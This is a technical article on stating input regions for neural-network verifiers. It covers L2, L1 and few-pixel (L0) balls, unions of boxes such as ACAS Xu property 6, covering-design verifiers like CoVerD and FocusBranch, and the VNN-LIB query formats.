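The gain was much larger on networks whose training had not kept the spectral norms small. One such network was a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on adversarial examples. At an L2 radius of 32/255, attacks put an upper bound of 63.5 percent on its verified accuracy. The naive Lipschitz bound verified nothing, the original SDP-CROWN verified 9 percent, and β-CROWN verified 12.5 percent. The new method verified 39.5 percent, or 49 percent with branch and bound.

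### One quadratic format for every shape

Another approach describes every region with quadratic inequalities from the start, so it doesn't need to replace a ball by a box. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, give such descriptions for four shapes:

| Region | Expressions that are nonnegative on the region |
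|---|---|
| Box | (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) for each input |
| Polytope Hx ≤ h | products of the slacks of two inequalities, (hᵢ − Hᵢx)(hⱼ − Hⱼx) |
| Ellipsoid | 1 − ‖Ax + b‖² |
| Zonotope | the box expressions for the variables that generate it |

An L2 ball is an ellipsoid with equal axes, so it needs only one expression. Fazlyab and colleagues describe the network in the same way. If a ReLU has input z and output r, then r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r(r − z) = 0. Further constraints can link pairs of neurons, even when the two are in different layers.

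To prove a property, the method multiplies these expressions by nonnegative weights and adds them to an expression that is positive exactly when the output is unsafe. At a counterexample, that expression would be positive and the others nonnegative, so if the total is never positive, no counterexample exists. Finding suitable weights is a semidefinite program, and changing the shape of the region changes only one part of that program.

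The weights for the region are unknowns in the program, so the solver can find the combination of inequalities that helps most with the property. But the method is incomplete. If the solver finds no suitable weights, the network may still be safe, and the failure doesn't produce a counterexample. Leaving out some constraints makes the program faster to solve but the bounds looser.

*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) examines when a related semidefinite relaxation is exact for the problem of finding the smallest L2 change to the input that brings the network's output within a given distance of a target. Under mild assumptions, the relaxation is generally exact for one hidden layer but usually loose for several. Describing the input region exactly therefore doesn't make the whole method exact.

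### Surrounding the ball with flat sides

A solver for linear arithmetic can still treat the ReLUs exactly if we enclose the ball in a polytope. The simplest choices are the box and the L1 ball from the table above, and either may give the tighter bound. In the running example, the square around the disc was inconclusive. The diamond around it, with L1 radius √2, limits x₁ + x₂ to √2 and so proves that y stays below 1.5. If the output were x₁, the square would give the exact maximum of 1 and the diamond would give √2.

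We can use both at once. Together, the constraints

|x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1 and |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1.42

describe an octagon around the disc. We have to round √2 up, because a limit of 1.41 would cut off a sliver of the disc near (0.707, 0.707), and an unsatisfiable answer would no longer cover it. Over the octagon, y is at most 1.42, so the query "y ≥ 1.5" is unsatisfiable there and therefore also on the disc.

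For the query "y ≥ 1.42", the octagon is too loose. A solver can return (0.71, 0.71), where the output is exactly 1.42. This point is 1.004 from the centre, just outside the disc. Moving it back to the edge of the disc gives an output of about 1.414, which is safe, so the query remains undecided.

The spurious point also tells us where to tighten the region. If p lies outside a ball with centre c and radius ε, the inequality

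(p − c)·(x − c) ≤ ε‖p − c‖

holds everywhere in the ball but fails at p. Its boundary touches the ball where the line from c to p crosses the surface. For p = (0.71, 0.71), it simplifies to x₁ + x₂ ≤ √2, which we round up to 1.4143. Adding this constraint limits y to 1.4143 and proves the query unsatisfiable.

In higher dimensions, the same construction intersects the box of radius ε with the L1 ball of radius √n ε. It requires only the L1 encoding, with its n auxiliary variables, and the bounds on each input. Since ‖d‖₂² is at most ‖d‖∞‖d‖₁, every point of the intersection is within n^(1/4) ε of the centre in L2 distance. For 784 pixels, this bound is about 5.3ε, compared with 28ε for the box or the L1 ball alone.

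#### Many sides from few constraints

A closer fit requires more sides. In the plane, the corners of a regular m-sided polygon fitted around the disc lie at 1/cos(π/m) times the disc's radius. An octagon's corners extend 8 percent beyond the disc, and reducing this excess to one part in a million takes 2,222 sides. In higher dimensions, the number of sides soon becomes impractically large. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2001), in *On Polyhedral Approximations of the Second-Order Cone*, note that even a polytope that extends to twice the ball's radius needs roughly e^(k/8) sides in k dimensions, or about 10⁵⁵ for k = 1,024.

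As with the L1 ball, auxiliary variables avoid the explosion. The result can't be exact, but Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show how to get as close as we like with few constraints. In the plane, their construction works like repeatedly folding a sheet of paper:

1. Replace x₁ and x₂ by their absolute values, which folds the plane into one quadrant.
2. Rotate by 45 degrees, so that the horizontal axis runs through the middle of the quadrant, and fold the lower half onto the upper half. Every point is now within 45 degrees of the horizontal axis.
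3. Rotate by 22.5 degrees and fold again, then by 11.25 degrees, and so on. Each fold halves the angle.
4. After the last fold, require the horizontal coordinate to be at most ε.

Folding and rotating don't change a point's distance from the centre. Once the angle is small, the horizontal coordinate nearly equals that distance, so one linear inequality on the coordinate is enough to bound the distance. A rotation is a linear equation, and a fold is an absolute value, which we write as two inequalities, as in the L1 encoding.

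Each fold after the one onto the first quadrant doubles the number of sides. Eleven such folds give a polygon with 4,096 sides that matches the disc to within one part in a million, using only 39 constraints and 24 auxiliary variables.

For more inputs, the construction works in pairs. It introduces a variable that is at least the length of (x₁, x₂), another for (x₃, x₄), and so on. It then pairs up the new variables and repeats this until a single variable remains, which must be at most ε. Each pair needs only the construction for the plane. With 1,024 inputs, there are ten rounds of pairing, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give these approximate sizes:

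| Largest excess over the radius | Auxiliary variables | Linear constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,203 | 6,006 |
| 0.1% | 5,784 | 13,566 |
| 0.0001% | 10,899 | 23,758 |

Making the approximation a thousand times more accurate roughly doubles its size. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also prove that no linear description can be smaller by more than a constant factor.

#### Exact coefficients and inner approximations

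The rotations use irrational numbers such as cos 45° = √½, which a solver that works with exact fractions can't represent. Careless rounding could cut off part of the ball. Kocuk (2019), in *Rational Polyhedral Outer-Approximations of the Second-Order Cone*, replaces the angles with nearby ones from right triangles with whole-number sides, so that their sines and cosines are fractions. For example, the triangle with sides 20, 21 and 29 has an angle of about 46.4°, with cosine 20/29 and sine 21/29.

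The approximation still contains the whole ball if each angle is at least half the previous one. For an accuracy of one part in a million in the plane, Kocuk's version also needs eleven rotations, and its largest coefficient is 1,339,885.

We can turn any of these outer approximations into an inner one by shrinking it. If the polytope extends at most 0.1 percent beyond the ball, dividing its size by 1.001 puts it entirely inside. *Polyhedral Approximation of Ellipsoidal Uncertainty Sets via Extended Formulations* also derives an inner approximation from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's construction. If the query is unsatisfiable on the outer polytope or satisfiable on the inner one, the same answer holds for the ball. Otherwise, any solution in the ball lies in the thin layer between the two polytopes, and we can use a more accurate approximation or one of the exact L2 methods.

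Kocuk notes that for problems without integer variables, solving the quadratic constraint directly is usually faster than solving a linear approximation. Integer variables can reverse this because linear programs are easier to restart during branch and bound. The approximation may therefore be worthwhile for mixed-integer encodings of ReLU networks. But Kocuk's experiments minimise linear functions over intersections of balls, so they don't show how much a verification query would gain.

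### Combining proofs for a box and an L1 ball

The octagon is the intersection of a box and an L1 ball that both contain the L2 ball. Croce and Hein consider the opposite case. They start with a network known to be safe on a box of radius ε∞ and on an L1 ball of radius ε₁ with the same centre, where neither region contains the other, and ask how large an L2 ball these two results cover.

The largest L2 ball contained in the union of the two regions has radius

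√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(n − 1)).

Croce and Hein also consider the convex hull of the union, which consists of all weighted averages of its points. The largest L2 ball inside the hull has radius

ε₁/√(ε₁/ε∞ − α + α²),

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. If ε₁ is a whole multiple of ε∞, this is simply √(ε₁ε∞). Unlike the radius for the union, it doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

For 784 pixels with ε∞ = 0.1 and ε₁ = 2.8, the box and the L1 ball each contain an L2 ball of radius 0.1. Their union contains an L2 ball of radius 0.139, and their convex hull contains one of radius 0.529, which is 3.8 times the radius for the union.

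The larger radius is valid only if safety on the two regions implies safety on the hull. This is true for an affine classifier, because an affine function that is positive at two points is positive at every weighted average of them. It is also true for a ReLU network if both regions lie within a single polytope on which the network is affine. Croce and Hein therefore train networks to push the boundaries of these polytopes away from the training images, in both L1 and L-infinity distance.

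For ReLU networks in general, the implication fails. Take the network

y = x₁ − 1 − ReLU(0.5 − x₂),

with the unsafe condition y ≥ 0.1, and let ε∞ = 1 and ε₁ = 1.5. On the box, x₁ is at most 1, so y is at most 0. Since ReLU(0.5 − x₂) is at least 0.5 − x₂, y is also at most x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, which is at most 0 on the L1 ball. Both queries are unsatisfiable.

The hull contains the L2 ball of radius 1.34. The point (1.15, 0.6) is about 1.30 from the centre, so it lies in that ball, and the output there is 0.15, which makes it a real counterexample. The two proofs together cover only the L2 ball of radius 1.12, the largest that fits inside the union.

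## Verifying a union of regions

Some input regions are unions of several pieces. For example, a property may apply to aircraft on the left or right but not to those ahead, or to every image that differs from a photograph in at most three pixels. If a region X is the union of pieces X₁, …, Xₘ, the property holds on X exactly when it holds on every piece, so a counterexample in any piece disproves it.

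If the query is satisfiable on one piece, it is satisfiable on X, even if the solver is still checking the other pieces. To show that it is unsatisfiable on X, we need an unsatisfiable answer for each of the m pieces.

The pieces may overlap, since checking some inputs twice takes time but can't change the answer. If the pieces leave a gap, however, every subquery can be unsatisfiable even though X contains a counterexample in the gap. For example, if we cut a box at x₁ = 0, the pieces x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≥ 0 overlap only where x₁ = 0, while the pieces x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≥ 0.001 leave out the inputs with 0 < x₁ < 0.001.

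Replacing the pieces of a union with one box that contains them all can produce spurious counterexamples. In the running example, let A be [−1, 0] × [−1, 1] and let B be [0, 1] × [−1, 0]. Together they form the square without its upper right quarter. On both pieces x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 1 and the query "y ≥ 1.5" is unsatisfiable. But the smallest box around A and B is the whole square, where a solver can return (1, 1), which has an output of 2 but lies in neither piece.

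The convex hull of A and B does better because it adds only the triangle between them. x₁ + x₂ is therefore still at most 1, and one query proves both pieces safe. This works only if the property also holds in the region the hull adds.

### Property 6 of the collision-avoidance benchmark

The standard small case is a property that Katz and colleagues define for one of the collision-avoidance networks (ACAS Xu). If another aircraft is far enough away, the network should advise "clear of conflict". The five inputs have these ranges:

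| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance | 12,000 to 62,000 feet |
| Bearing of the other aircraft | 0.7 to 3.141592 radians, or −3.141592 to −0.7 |
| Its heading relative to ours | −3.141592 to −3.136592 radians |
| Our speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Its speed | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

A bearing of zero is straight ahead, so the property leaves out a wedge of about 80 degrees in front. The region consists of two boxes that differ only in the bearing, so their convex hull is the same as their bounding box and includes the wedge. A query over the hull would require "clear of conflict" even for aircraft approaching head-on, which the property excludes.

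The two ranges nearly meet behind the aircraft, where π and −π are the same direction. Physically, the region is a single arc, split in two only because of how the network measures angles. Rounding π to 3.141592 leaves a gap between the two pieces that the proof doesn't cover. The gap is about an inch wide at 62,000 feet, so it hardly matters in practice.

Reluplex needed 180,288 seconds (about 50 hours) and 548,496 case splits to prove property 6. Today's leading tools solve such queries in minutes.

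Branch and bound needs almost no changes to handle a union of regions. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* is a worked example for the 2026 release of MATLAB. To prove property 6, it starts with two boxes in its queue. The program tries to prove up to 8,192 boxes at a time, searches the unproven ones for counterexamples, and splits the rest into smaller boxes.

### Separate queries, an "or", or selector variables

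The simplest approach is to run one query per piece. Any verifier that accepts the pieces can do this, the queries can run in parallel, and each run computes its bounds over a smaller region. On B, for example, x₁ − x₂ ranges from 0 to 2, so the second ReLU is never off. Over A and B together, the range is −2 to 2, so the ReLU can be on or off. But each run starts from scratch, even if the previous one has already done most of the same computation.

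#### A Boolean "or"

An SMT solver can take the union as part of its formula:

(0.7 ≤ θ ≤ 3.141592) or (−3.141592 ≤ θ ≤ −0.7).

The solver tries one side and, if that leads to a contradiction, the other. Anything it derives without using the limits of a particular piece holds for all of them. In the query over A and B, if the first ReLU is off, y can't be positive, so this ReLU must be on in any counterexample. The solver needs to derive this only once, but it has to rule out x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5 separately on each piece, because that step uses the piece's own limits.

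Katz and colleagues describe how a solver can also use conflict analysis to skip choices that played no part in a contradiction. If the solver has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the first five, it can undo the last three at once. In the same way, it can avoid trying a second piece when the choice of piece was irrelevant to the contradiction.

*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the exponential growth in cases to activation functions. A union of a few input regions adds little to that growth. Two boxes at most double the number of cases, as would one more ReLU in a network that already has 300.

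#### Binary selectors and the size of M

In a MILP, binary variables select the piece. For A and B we need only one, s, with s = 1 for A and s = 0 for B. We keep the limits of the whole square and add

x₁ ≤ M(1 − s), x₁ ≥ −Ms and x₂ ≤ Ms.

This is known as a big-M formulation because the constant M switches off the limits of the piece that isn't selected. Any M of at least 1 is correct when s is 0 or 1, but as in the ReLU encoding, a larger M weakens the relaxation, in which s can be a fraction. With M = 1, adding the first and third constraints gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 for every s, so the solver can prove the query unsatisfiable without trying the pieces separately. With M = 2, the relaxation allows s = ½ and x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the spurious counterexample remains until the solver branches on s.

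A formulation due to the mathematician Egon Balas avoids M. Suppose piece i is a nonempty polytope Hᵢx ≤ hᵢ. We give each piece its own copy xⁱ of the inputs and its own binary variable sᵢ, and require

x = x¹ + … + xᵐ, Hᵢxⁱ ≤ hᵢsᵢ for every i, and s₁ + … + sₘ = 1.

If sᵢ = 0, then xⁱ must be zero, because the piece is bounded. The selected copy must lie in its piece, and x equals that copy. If the sᵢ are fractions, x is a weighted average of points from the pieces, so the relaxed region is exactly the convex hull of the union, and no linear relaxation of the region can be tighter. The encoding needs m copies of the inputs but only one copy of the network.

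Boxes don't need the copies. If box i has lower limits lᵢ and upper limits uᵢ, the constraints

s₁l₁ + … + sₘlₘ ≤ x ≤ s₁u₁ + … + sₘuₘ

give the same hull. For A and B, these are the constraints above with M = 1.

For property 6, even the tightest relaxation includes the wedge in front of the aircraft. If the network's output there is a turn, the solver has to branch on the selector, which is effectively the same as running two queries. Separate queries are therefore a good default for a few distant pieces. An "or" is worth trying when much of the proof doesn't depend on which piece the input is in, and selectors are worth trying when the hull adds little to the union. Selectors also suit optimisation over the whole union, such as finding the nearest counterexample, because a good solution in one piece lets the solver discard others without searching them fully.

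### Images with a few changed pixels

Selectors can describe unions far too large to list. An L0 ball of radius t contains the images that differ from the original in at most t pixels, each of which can take any valid value. Every choice of t pixels gives a box in which those pixels are free and the others keep their original values. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the number of boxes grows quickly:

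| Free pixels | Boxes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 306,936 |
| 3 | 80,007,984 |
| 4 | about 16 billion |
| 5 | about 2.4 trillion |
| 6 | about 320 trillion |

The bounding box is useless here because it contains every valid image. A MILP can instead use one binary variable pⱼ per pixel. With original values cⱼ and pixel limits 0 and 1, the constraints are

cⱼ(1 − pⱼ) ≤ xⱼ ≤ cⱼ + (1 − cⱼ)pⱼ for every pixel, and p₁ + … + p₇₈₄ ≤ t.

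If pⱼ = 0, the pixel can't change. When the pⱼ can be fractions, the constraints describe the convex hull that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen found, which is the intersection of a box and a polytope resembling an L1 ball. The 784 selectors replace trillions of boxes, but the solver may still have to search many combinations.

#### Covering many small boxes with fewer large ones

If a classifier is safe when 30 particular pixels are free, it is also safe when only three of those 30 are free, so one query can replace thousands. A covering design is a collection of pixel sets, called blocks, such that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block.

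The Fano plane is a small example. It covers every pair of points from 1 to 7 with seven blocks:

{1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5}, {1, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 6}, {1, 5, 7}, {3, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 7}.

For an image with seven pixels, seven queries that each leave three pixels free can replace 21 queries that each leave two free. The larger boxes are outer approximations, so a counterexample that changes all three free pixels is spurious.

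Calzone, which Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen published in 2023, uses this idea for complete verification. It submits each block to GPUPoly, a bound-propagation verifier that runs on graphics processors. If GPUPoly can't prove a block safe, Calzone covers that block with smaller ones and tries again. Once a block has only t pixels, a MILP solver determines exactly whether it is safe. Beforehand, Calzone samples blocks of different sizes and uses the success rates and times to choose the sizes that should make verification fastest.

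The number of blocks in the first covering largely determines the running time. In *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) reduce this number by using very efficient coverings from finite geometry. These exist only for certain numbers of points, so their verifier, CoVerD, takes a larger covering, keeps 784 randomly chosen points and deletes the rest from every block. If we keep points 1 to 4 of the Fano plane, for example, we get {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 4} and {3, 4}, plus single points that we can ignore. These blocks still cover all six pairs, but they differ in size.

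One run with four free pixels shows how the choice of covering works:

| Candidate covering | Average block size | Success rate at about that size | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 292,561 blocks | 34.1 pixels | 94% | 21.2 minutes |
| 137,561 blocks | 41.3 pixels | 66% | 27.9 minutes |

Although the first candidate has twice as many blocks, CoVerD selected it because fewer of them would need refining. The proof took 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors and 659,326 calls to GPUPoly, none of them on a four-pixel block. At roughly 16 milliseconds per block, GPUPoly would have needed about a year on the same machine to check all 16 billion four-pixel blocks.

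On average, CoVerD proved safety 2.8 times faster than Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times faster for five. Finding a counterexample usually takes much less work than proving safety, because the search can stop at the first one. For one digit classifier and five pixels, Shapira and colleagues report an average of 1.73 million completed GPUPoly checks when the classifier was safe and about 36,000 when it wasn't.

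Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen later tightened the check on each block. When a block has 34 pixels but only four may change, they bound a weighted sum using the four largest effects instead of all 34. This made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

#### Proving many pieces safe at once

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent method, which shares more work between overlapping pieces. Each subproblem has a focus set of pixels and a level l, and at most t − l of the changed pixels may lie outside the focus set. If t = 5, l = 1 and the focus set contains only pixel 3, then pixel 3 and any four other pixels can change. If the verifier proves this subproblem safe, it can discard all 15.5 billion five-pixel sets that contain pixel 3.

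If the proof fails, FocusBranch adds a second pixel to the focus set and raises the level to 2. It can skip the pair {3, 8} if it has already proved pixel 3 or pixel 8 safe in this way. Deng and colleagues note that making the subproblems disjoint would tighten their bounds slightly but prevent most of this skipping. Overlap can also waste time, because different blocks of a covering design may repeat the same checks. FocusBranch samples subproblems to choose whether to start with small focus sets or with a covering design.

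Deng and colleagues compared the methods on five-pixel queries for digit and clothing classifiers, after removing images with known counterexamples. Each query had a limit of 30 minutes:

| Method | Fully connected networks, 421 queries | Convolutional networks, 319 queries |
|---|---|---|
| CoVerD | 1 | 99 |
| CoVerD with the tighter bounds | 179 | 196 |
| FocusBranch | 367 | 274 |

Part of the improvement comes from processing many subproblems at once on the graphics processors. In a test without any parallel processing, mostly on queries with five or six pixels, FocusBranch still verified 292 queries on fully connected networks, while CoVerD with the tighter bounds verified 197. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch verified 140 and CoVerD verified 155. FocusBranch nearly always started with a covering design on these networks, as CoVerD does, so it had little extra work to share.

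A single MILP with an L0 constraint was surprisingly competitive on the fully connected networks. Over all queries with three to six pixels, it verified 1,245, compared with 1,235 for CoVerD with the tighter bounds and 1,599 for FocusBranch. But it verified none on convolutional networks. All these networks are small by current standards; the largest had 34,688 neurons. On that network, FocusBranch verified eight of nine images for three pixels, with a one-hour limit per image.

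### When some pieces time out

If the queries on some pieces are unsatisfiable and the others time out, the query over the union is undecided, but the property still holds on every finished piece. For example, if the solver proves property 6 on the box with positive bearings and times out on the other box, the property holds for aircraft on the left. We can't infer that it also holds for aircraft on the right, because training doesn't guarantee a symmetric network.

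The MathWorks program tracks the share of the volume still unproved. This is a useful measure of progress when the pieces don't overlap, but it doesn't measure how likely the unproved part is to be safe. If we prove A and B safe and then time out on the upper right quarter of the square, we have covered 75 percent of the volume, but all the counterexamples are in the remaining quarter. The unsafe inputs fill only 2.6 percent of the square, so even 97 percent coverage could miss them all.

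The boxes in an L0 ball have no volume because most of their pixels are fixed, so we count pixel sets instead. A set of t pixels remains open only if every block that contains it is unfinished. Suppose the query for the Fano block {1, 2, 3} times out and the queries for the other six blocks are unsatisfiable. Then 18 of the 21 pairs are safe, and we can check {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} with three smaller queries. Even without those three queries, the classifier is proved safe against any one-pixel change, because every pixel lies in a finished block.

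## Stating the region for a particular tool

A correct formula for the region is useful only if the verifier's input format can express it, and some formats cannot express certain shapes. Most tools take the network as a file in the ONNX exchange format and the query as a text file in the VNN-LIB format.

### The same square in VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0

As Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues explain in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (2023), version 1.0 borrows the notation of SMT-LIB, the standard language for SMT solvers. Operators come first, so `(<= X_0 1.0)` means that X_0 is at most 1. The running query on the square looks like this:

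```
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 1.5))
```

Numbering starts at zero, so X_0 and X_1 are x₁ and x₂. The first four assertions give the region, and the last gives the unsafe condition. In version 2.0, the same query declares the network first:

```
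(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (>= Y[0] 1.5))
```

A complete file also starts with a line that states the version.

#### What version 2.0 fixes

Version 1.0 had no formal grammar or semantics, and Roy and colleagues report that tools developed incompatible variants. Even the last assertion was open to interpretation. Demarchi and colleagues treat the output constraints as a description of the safe outputs, so a verifier would check whether y ≥ 1.5 on the whole square. In the competition, the file describes a counterexample, and the verifier checks whether y ≥ 1.5 for at least one input in the square.

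Pixel numbering could also cause errors, because version 1.0 allows a single running index for a multi-dimensional array. Demarchi and colleagues call the order row-major, meaning the last index changes fastest, but in their formula the first index does. In an array with two rows and three columns, counting from 0, the second element of the first row is number 1 in row-major order and number 2 by the formula. If a tool follows a different convention from the query, it applies the bounds to the wrong pixels.

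Version 2.0 uses one index per dimension, as in X[0,2]. Under its formal semantics, as in the competition, the solver looks for an input that makes every assertion true. The query declares a number type for each input and output, such as float32, or real if the solver may ignore rounding. A comparison can't mix types, not even float16 and float32. Roy and colleagues formalised these definitions in the proof assistant Agda to check that they are consistent.

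#### Discs, unions and L1 balls

The grammar allows products of variables, so the disc of radius 1 takes one line:

```
(assert (<= (+ (* X[0] X[0]) (* X[1] X[1])) 1.0))
```

It also allows "or". Adding the following line to the square removes the upper right quarter and leaves the union of the boxes A and B from the previous section:

```
(assert (or (<= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[1] 0.0)))
```

A file can therefore state an L2 ball or a union exactly, whether or not the chosen tool can solve the query.

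L1 balls are harder to state because the compact encoding needs one auxiliary variable per input, and VNN-LIB queries can refer only to values in the network. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey attribute this restriction to the bounding methods that most solvers rely on (*Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*). For two inputs, the ball is a diamond, and we can list its four sides. For a digit image, we can instead add 784 dummy inputs that the first layer multiplies by zero, and use them as the auxiliary variables. The tool must then accept linear constraints that link several inputs.

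It is unclear whether version 1.0 allowed such constraints. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the things it could not express, while Roy and colleagues write that both versions have the same arithmetic operations. In practice, whether a tool accepts these constraints depends on its parser.

### How tools report what they support

SMT-LIB names subsets of its language, called logics, so that a file can specify, for example, that it needs only linear real arithmetic. VNN-LIB 2.0 also has logics, for the subsets that different verifiers may support. Daggitt (2025) announced them in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, along with a standard command-line interface through which a verifier reports its capabilities. A tool can report, for instance, that it accepts only queries about a single network. Its developers can then adopt the new format without supporting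 every feature.

The VNN-LIB Solver Database collects these reports automatically by installing each registered solver, running its `supports` command and recording the output. Users can then search for solvers that meet their requirements. For example, `vnnfilter --arithmetic POLY --operators Conv` looks for solvers that accept convolutional layers and polynomial arithmetic, which an L2 ball needs. A match shows that a solver accepts the constraint, but not how quickly or how often it reaches an answer.

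Benchmark designers adopted version 2.0 quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition came in both formats, and that four of the six in the extended track came only in version 2.0. Tools fell back to the older file when they didn't support a construct, so a good score doesn't prove that a tool can read every 2.0 constraint.

### Which shapes current verifiers accept

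The tool descriptions in the 2026 competition report cover methods and hardware, but not the input shapes each tool accepts, so the table below combines them with other publications. "Exact" means the search can settle the query given enough time, "bounds" means the tool relies on bounds that may leave the query undecided, and a dash means these publications don't show that the tool supports the shape.

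| Tool | Date of evidence | Box | Linear constraints | L1 ball | L2 ball | Union of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2025–2026 | exact | – | bounds | bounds | yes |
| Marabou | 2024 | exact | exact | exact, with auxiliary variables | – | one query per box |
| NNV | 2026 | exact | exact | exact, as a polytope | – | yes |
| NeuralSAT | 2026 | exact | – | – | – | yes |
| PyRAT | 2026 | bounds, with splitting | bounds | – | – | yes |
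| MIPVerify | 2017 | exact | exact | exact | exact | exact |

The L2 entry for α,β-CROWN comes from tests by Chiu and colleagues, in which the tool's bounds left most images undecided. The L1 entry is inferred from the fact that bound propagation handles both balls with the same dual-norm formula. The tool also uses linear constraints internally, through *Clip-and-Verify*, but that doesn't show that users can supply their own.

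Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. Wu (2024) lists four kinds of constraint in a Marabou query: bounds, equations and inequalities, piecewise-linear constraints, and nonlinear constraints. This list doesn't show whether the nonlinear constraints can include products of inputs. Vehicle, a compiler that calls Marabou, doesn't let users multiply variables in their specifications, according to its documentation page *Verifying a specification*.

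NNV represents regions as star sets, which are sets of points c + Vα where α satisfies a list of linear inequalities. Every polytope has this form, so the entries for linear constraints and L1 balls follow from the representation. NNV tries looser bounds first and computes the exact set of outputs when it can. PyRAT's developers say its zonotopes let it handle the new relations between inputs that version 2.0 allows.

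MIPVerify is the software of Tjeng and colleagues. Its row describes the regions their formulation covers. The formulation handles the L2 ball by minimising the distance. A user may still have to write code to supply an unusual polytope.

### Which shapes the competitions use

*TorchVNNLIB*, a 2026 blog post about a parser, classifies the query files from the 2024 competition. About 82 percent had a single box, meaning one set of input bounds, and most of the rest used "or" to combine several boxes or several complete properties.

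The 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks across its two tracks, according to Kaulen and colleagues. Fifteen of the 24 in the main track a year later have a date from 2022 to 2024 in their names, so the shapes probably changed little between the two years. The 2026 descriptions include these regions:

| Region | Benchmark | How the query states it |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity ball | Vision transformers, certified training | the same radius for every pixel |
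| Box with unequal sides | Sentence classification (safeNLP) | the smallest box around variants of a sentence, each encoded as 30 numbers |
| Bounding box of a curve | Indoor camera images (MetaRoom) | each pixel's lowest and highest value as the camera moves |
| Union of boxes | Collision avoidance, property 6 | two ranges for the bearing |
| Ring | Neural controllers (lsnc) | c₁ < V(x) < c₂, where V is a learned function |

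In the camera benchmark, moving the camera along one axis produces a one-parameter curve of images, but the query uses a box in which all 5,376 input values can vary independently. A counterexample may therefore be an image that no camera position produces.

No benchmark description mentions an L1 or L2 ball. One of the benchmarks available only in version 2.0 concerns adaptive cruise control and has "non_linear" in its name, but the competition report doesn't describe its region. Competition results are therefore good evidence of how a tool performs on boxes, but little evidence of how it performs on L1 or L2 balls.

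### Two workarounds for tools that accept only boxes

#### A linear layer in front of the network

In the plane, the L1 ball is a square turned by 45 degrees, so we can produce it from a box. For the running example, let z₁ and z₂ each range from −1 to 1, and set

x₁ = ½(z₁ + z₂) and x₂ = ½(z₁ − z₂).

Then x₁ + x₂ = z₁ and x₁ − x₂ = z₂. Since |x₁| + |x₂| is always the larger of |x₁ + x₂| and |x₁ − x₂|, the points x fill exactly the L1 ball of radius 1. With these formulas in front as a linear layer, the network becomes

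y = ReLU(z₁) − ½ ReLU(z₂).

The output can't exceed 1, so even interval arithmetic proves that the query "y ≥ 1.5" is unsatisfiable.

The same method works for any zonotope. If its centre is c and its vectors are the columns of a matrix G, the new layer computes Gz + c. If the original first layer computes Wx + b, we can merge the two into one layer with weights WG and constants Wc + b, so the network gets no deeper. If the tool returns a counterexample z, the original network's input is x = Gz + c. In three or more dimensions, an L1 ball is not a zonotope and needs a different approach.

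The added part doesn't have to be linear. The competition's distribution-shift benchmark puts a generative network in front of a digit classifier. The query fixes an image and varies the numbers that control how the generator shears it, so the region contains every sheared version the generator can produce.

#### An extra output that measures distance

The other workaround moves the region into the unsafe condition. We give the tool a box that contains the region, and add an output that computes the distance from the centre. For the L1 ball in the running example, the extra output is

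r = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂) = |x₁| + |x₂|.

We declare two outputs instead of one, keep the square as the input region, and require both conditions at once:

```
(assert (>= Y[0] 1.5))
(assert (<= Y[1] 1.0))
```

The point (1, 1) is no longer a counterexample, because r = 2 there. No other point is a counterexample either. Since y ≤ ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ |x₁| + |x₂|, y never exceeds r, so it can't reach 1.5 when r is at most 1.

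This query is exact, but it may be slower than one that constrains the inputs directly. It adds two ReLUs per input (one with the formula that Carlini and colleagues used), and the tool computes its bounds over the whole box. In the example, y can be as high as 2 and r as low as 0 on the square, so a tool that bounds each output separately has to split the region. Bounding the difference y − r is more effective, because the two conditions together require the difference to be at least 0.5 and it never exceeds 0.

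For an L2 ball, the extra output is the sum of the squares (xⱼ − cⱼ)². ReLU networks compute only piecewise-linear functions, so this needs a squaring unit and a tool that supports it. Ladner and colleagues list two benchmarks whose networks already contain squares or other quadratic functions. A verifier can bound a square from below by a straight line, because t² ≥ 2pt − p² for every p. In the running example, using p = 0.75 for both inputs gives

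x₁² + x₂² ≥ 1.5(x₁ + x₂) − 1.125.

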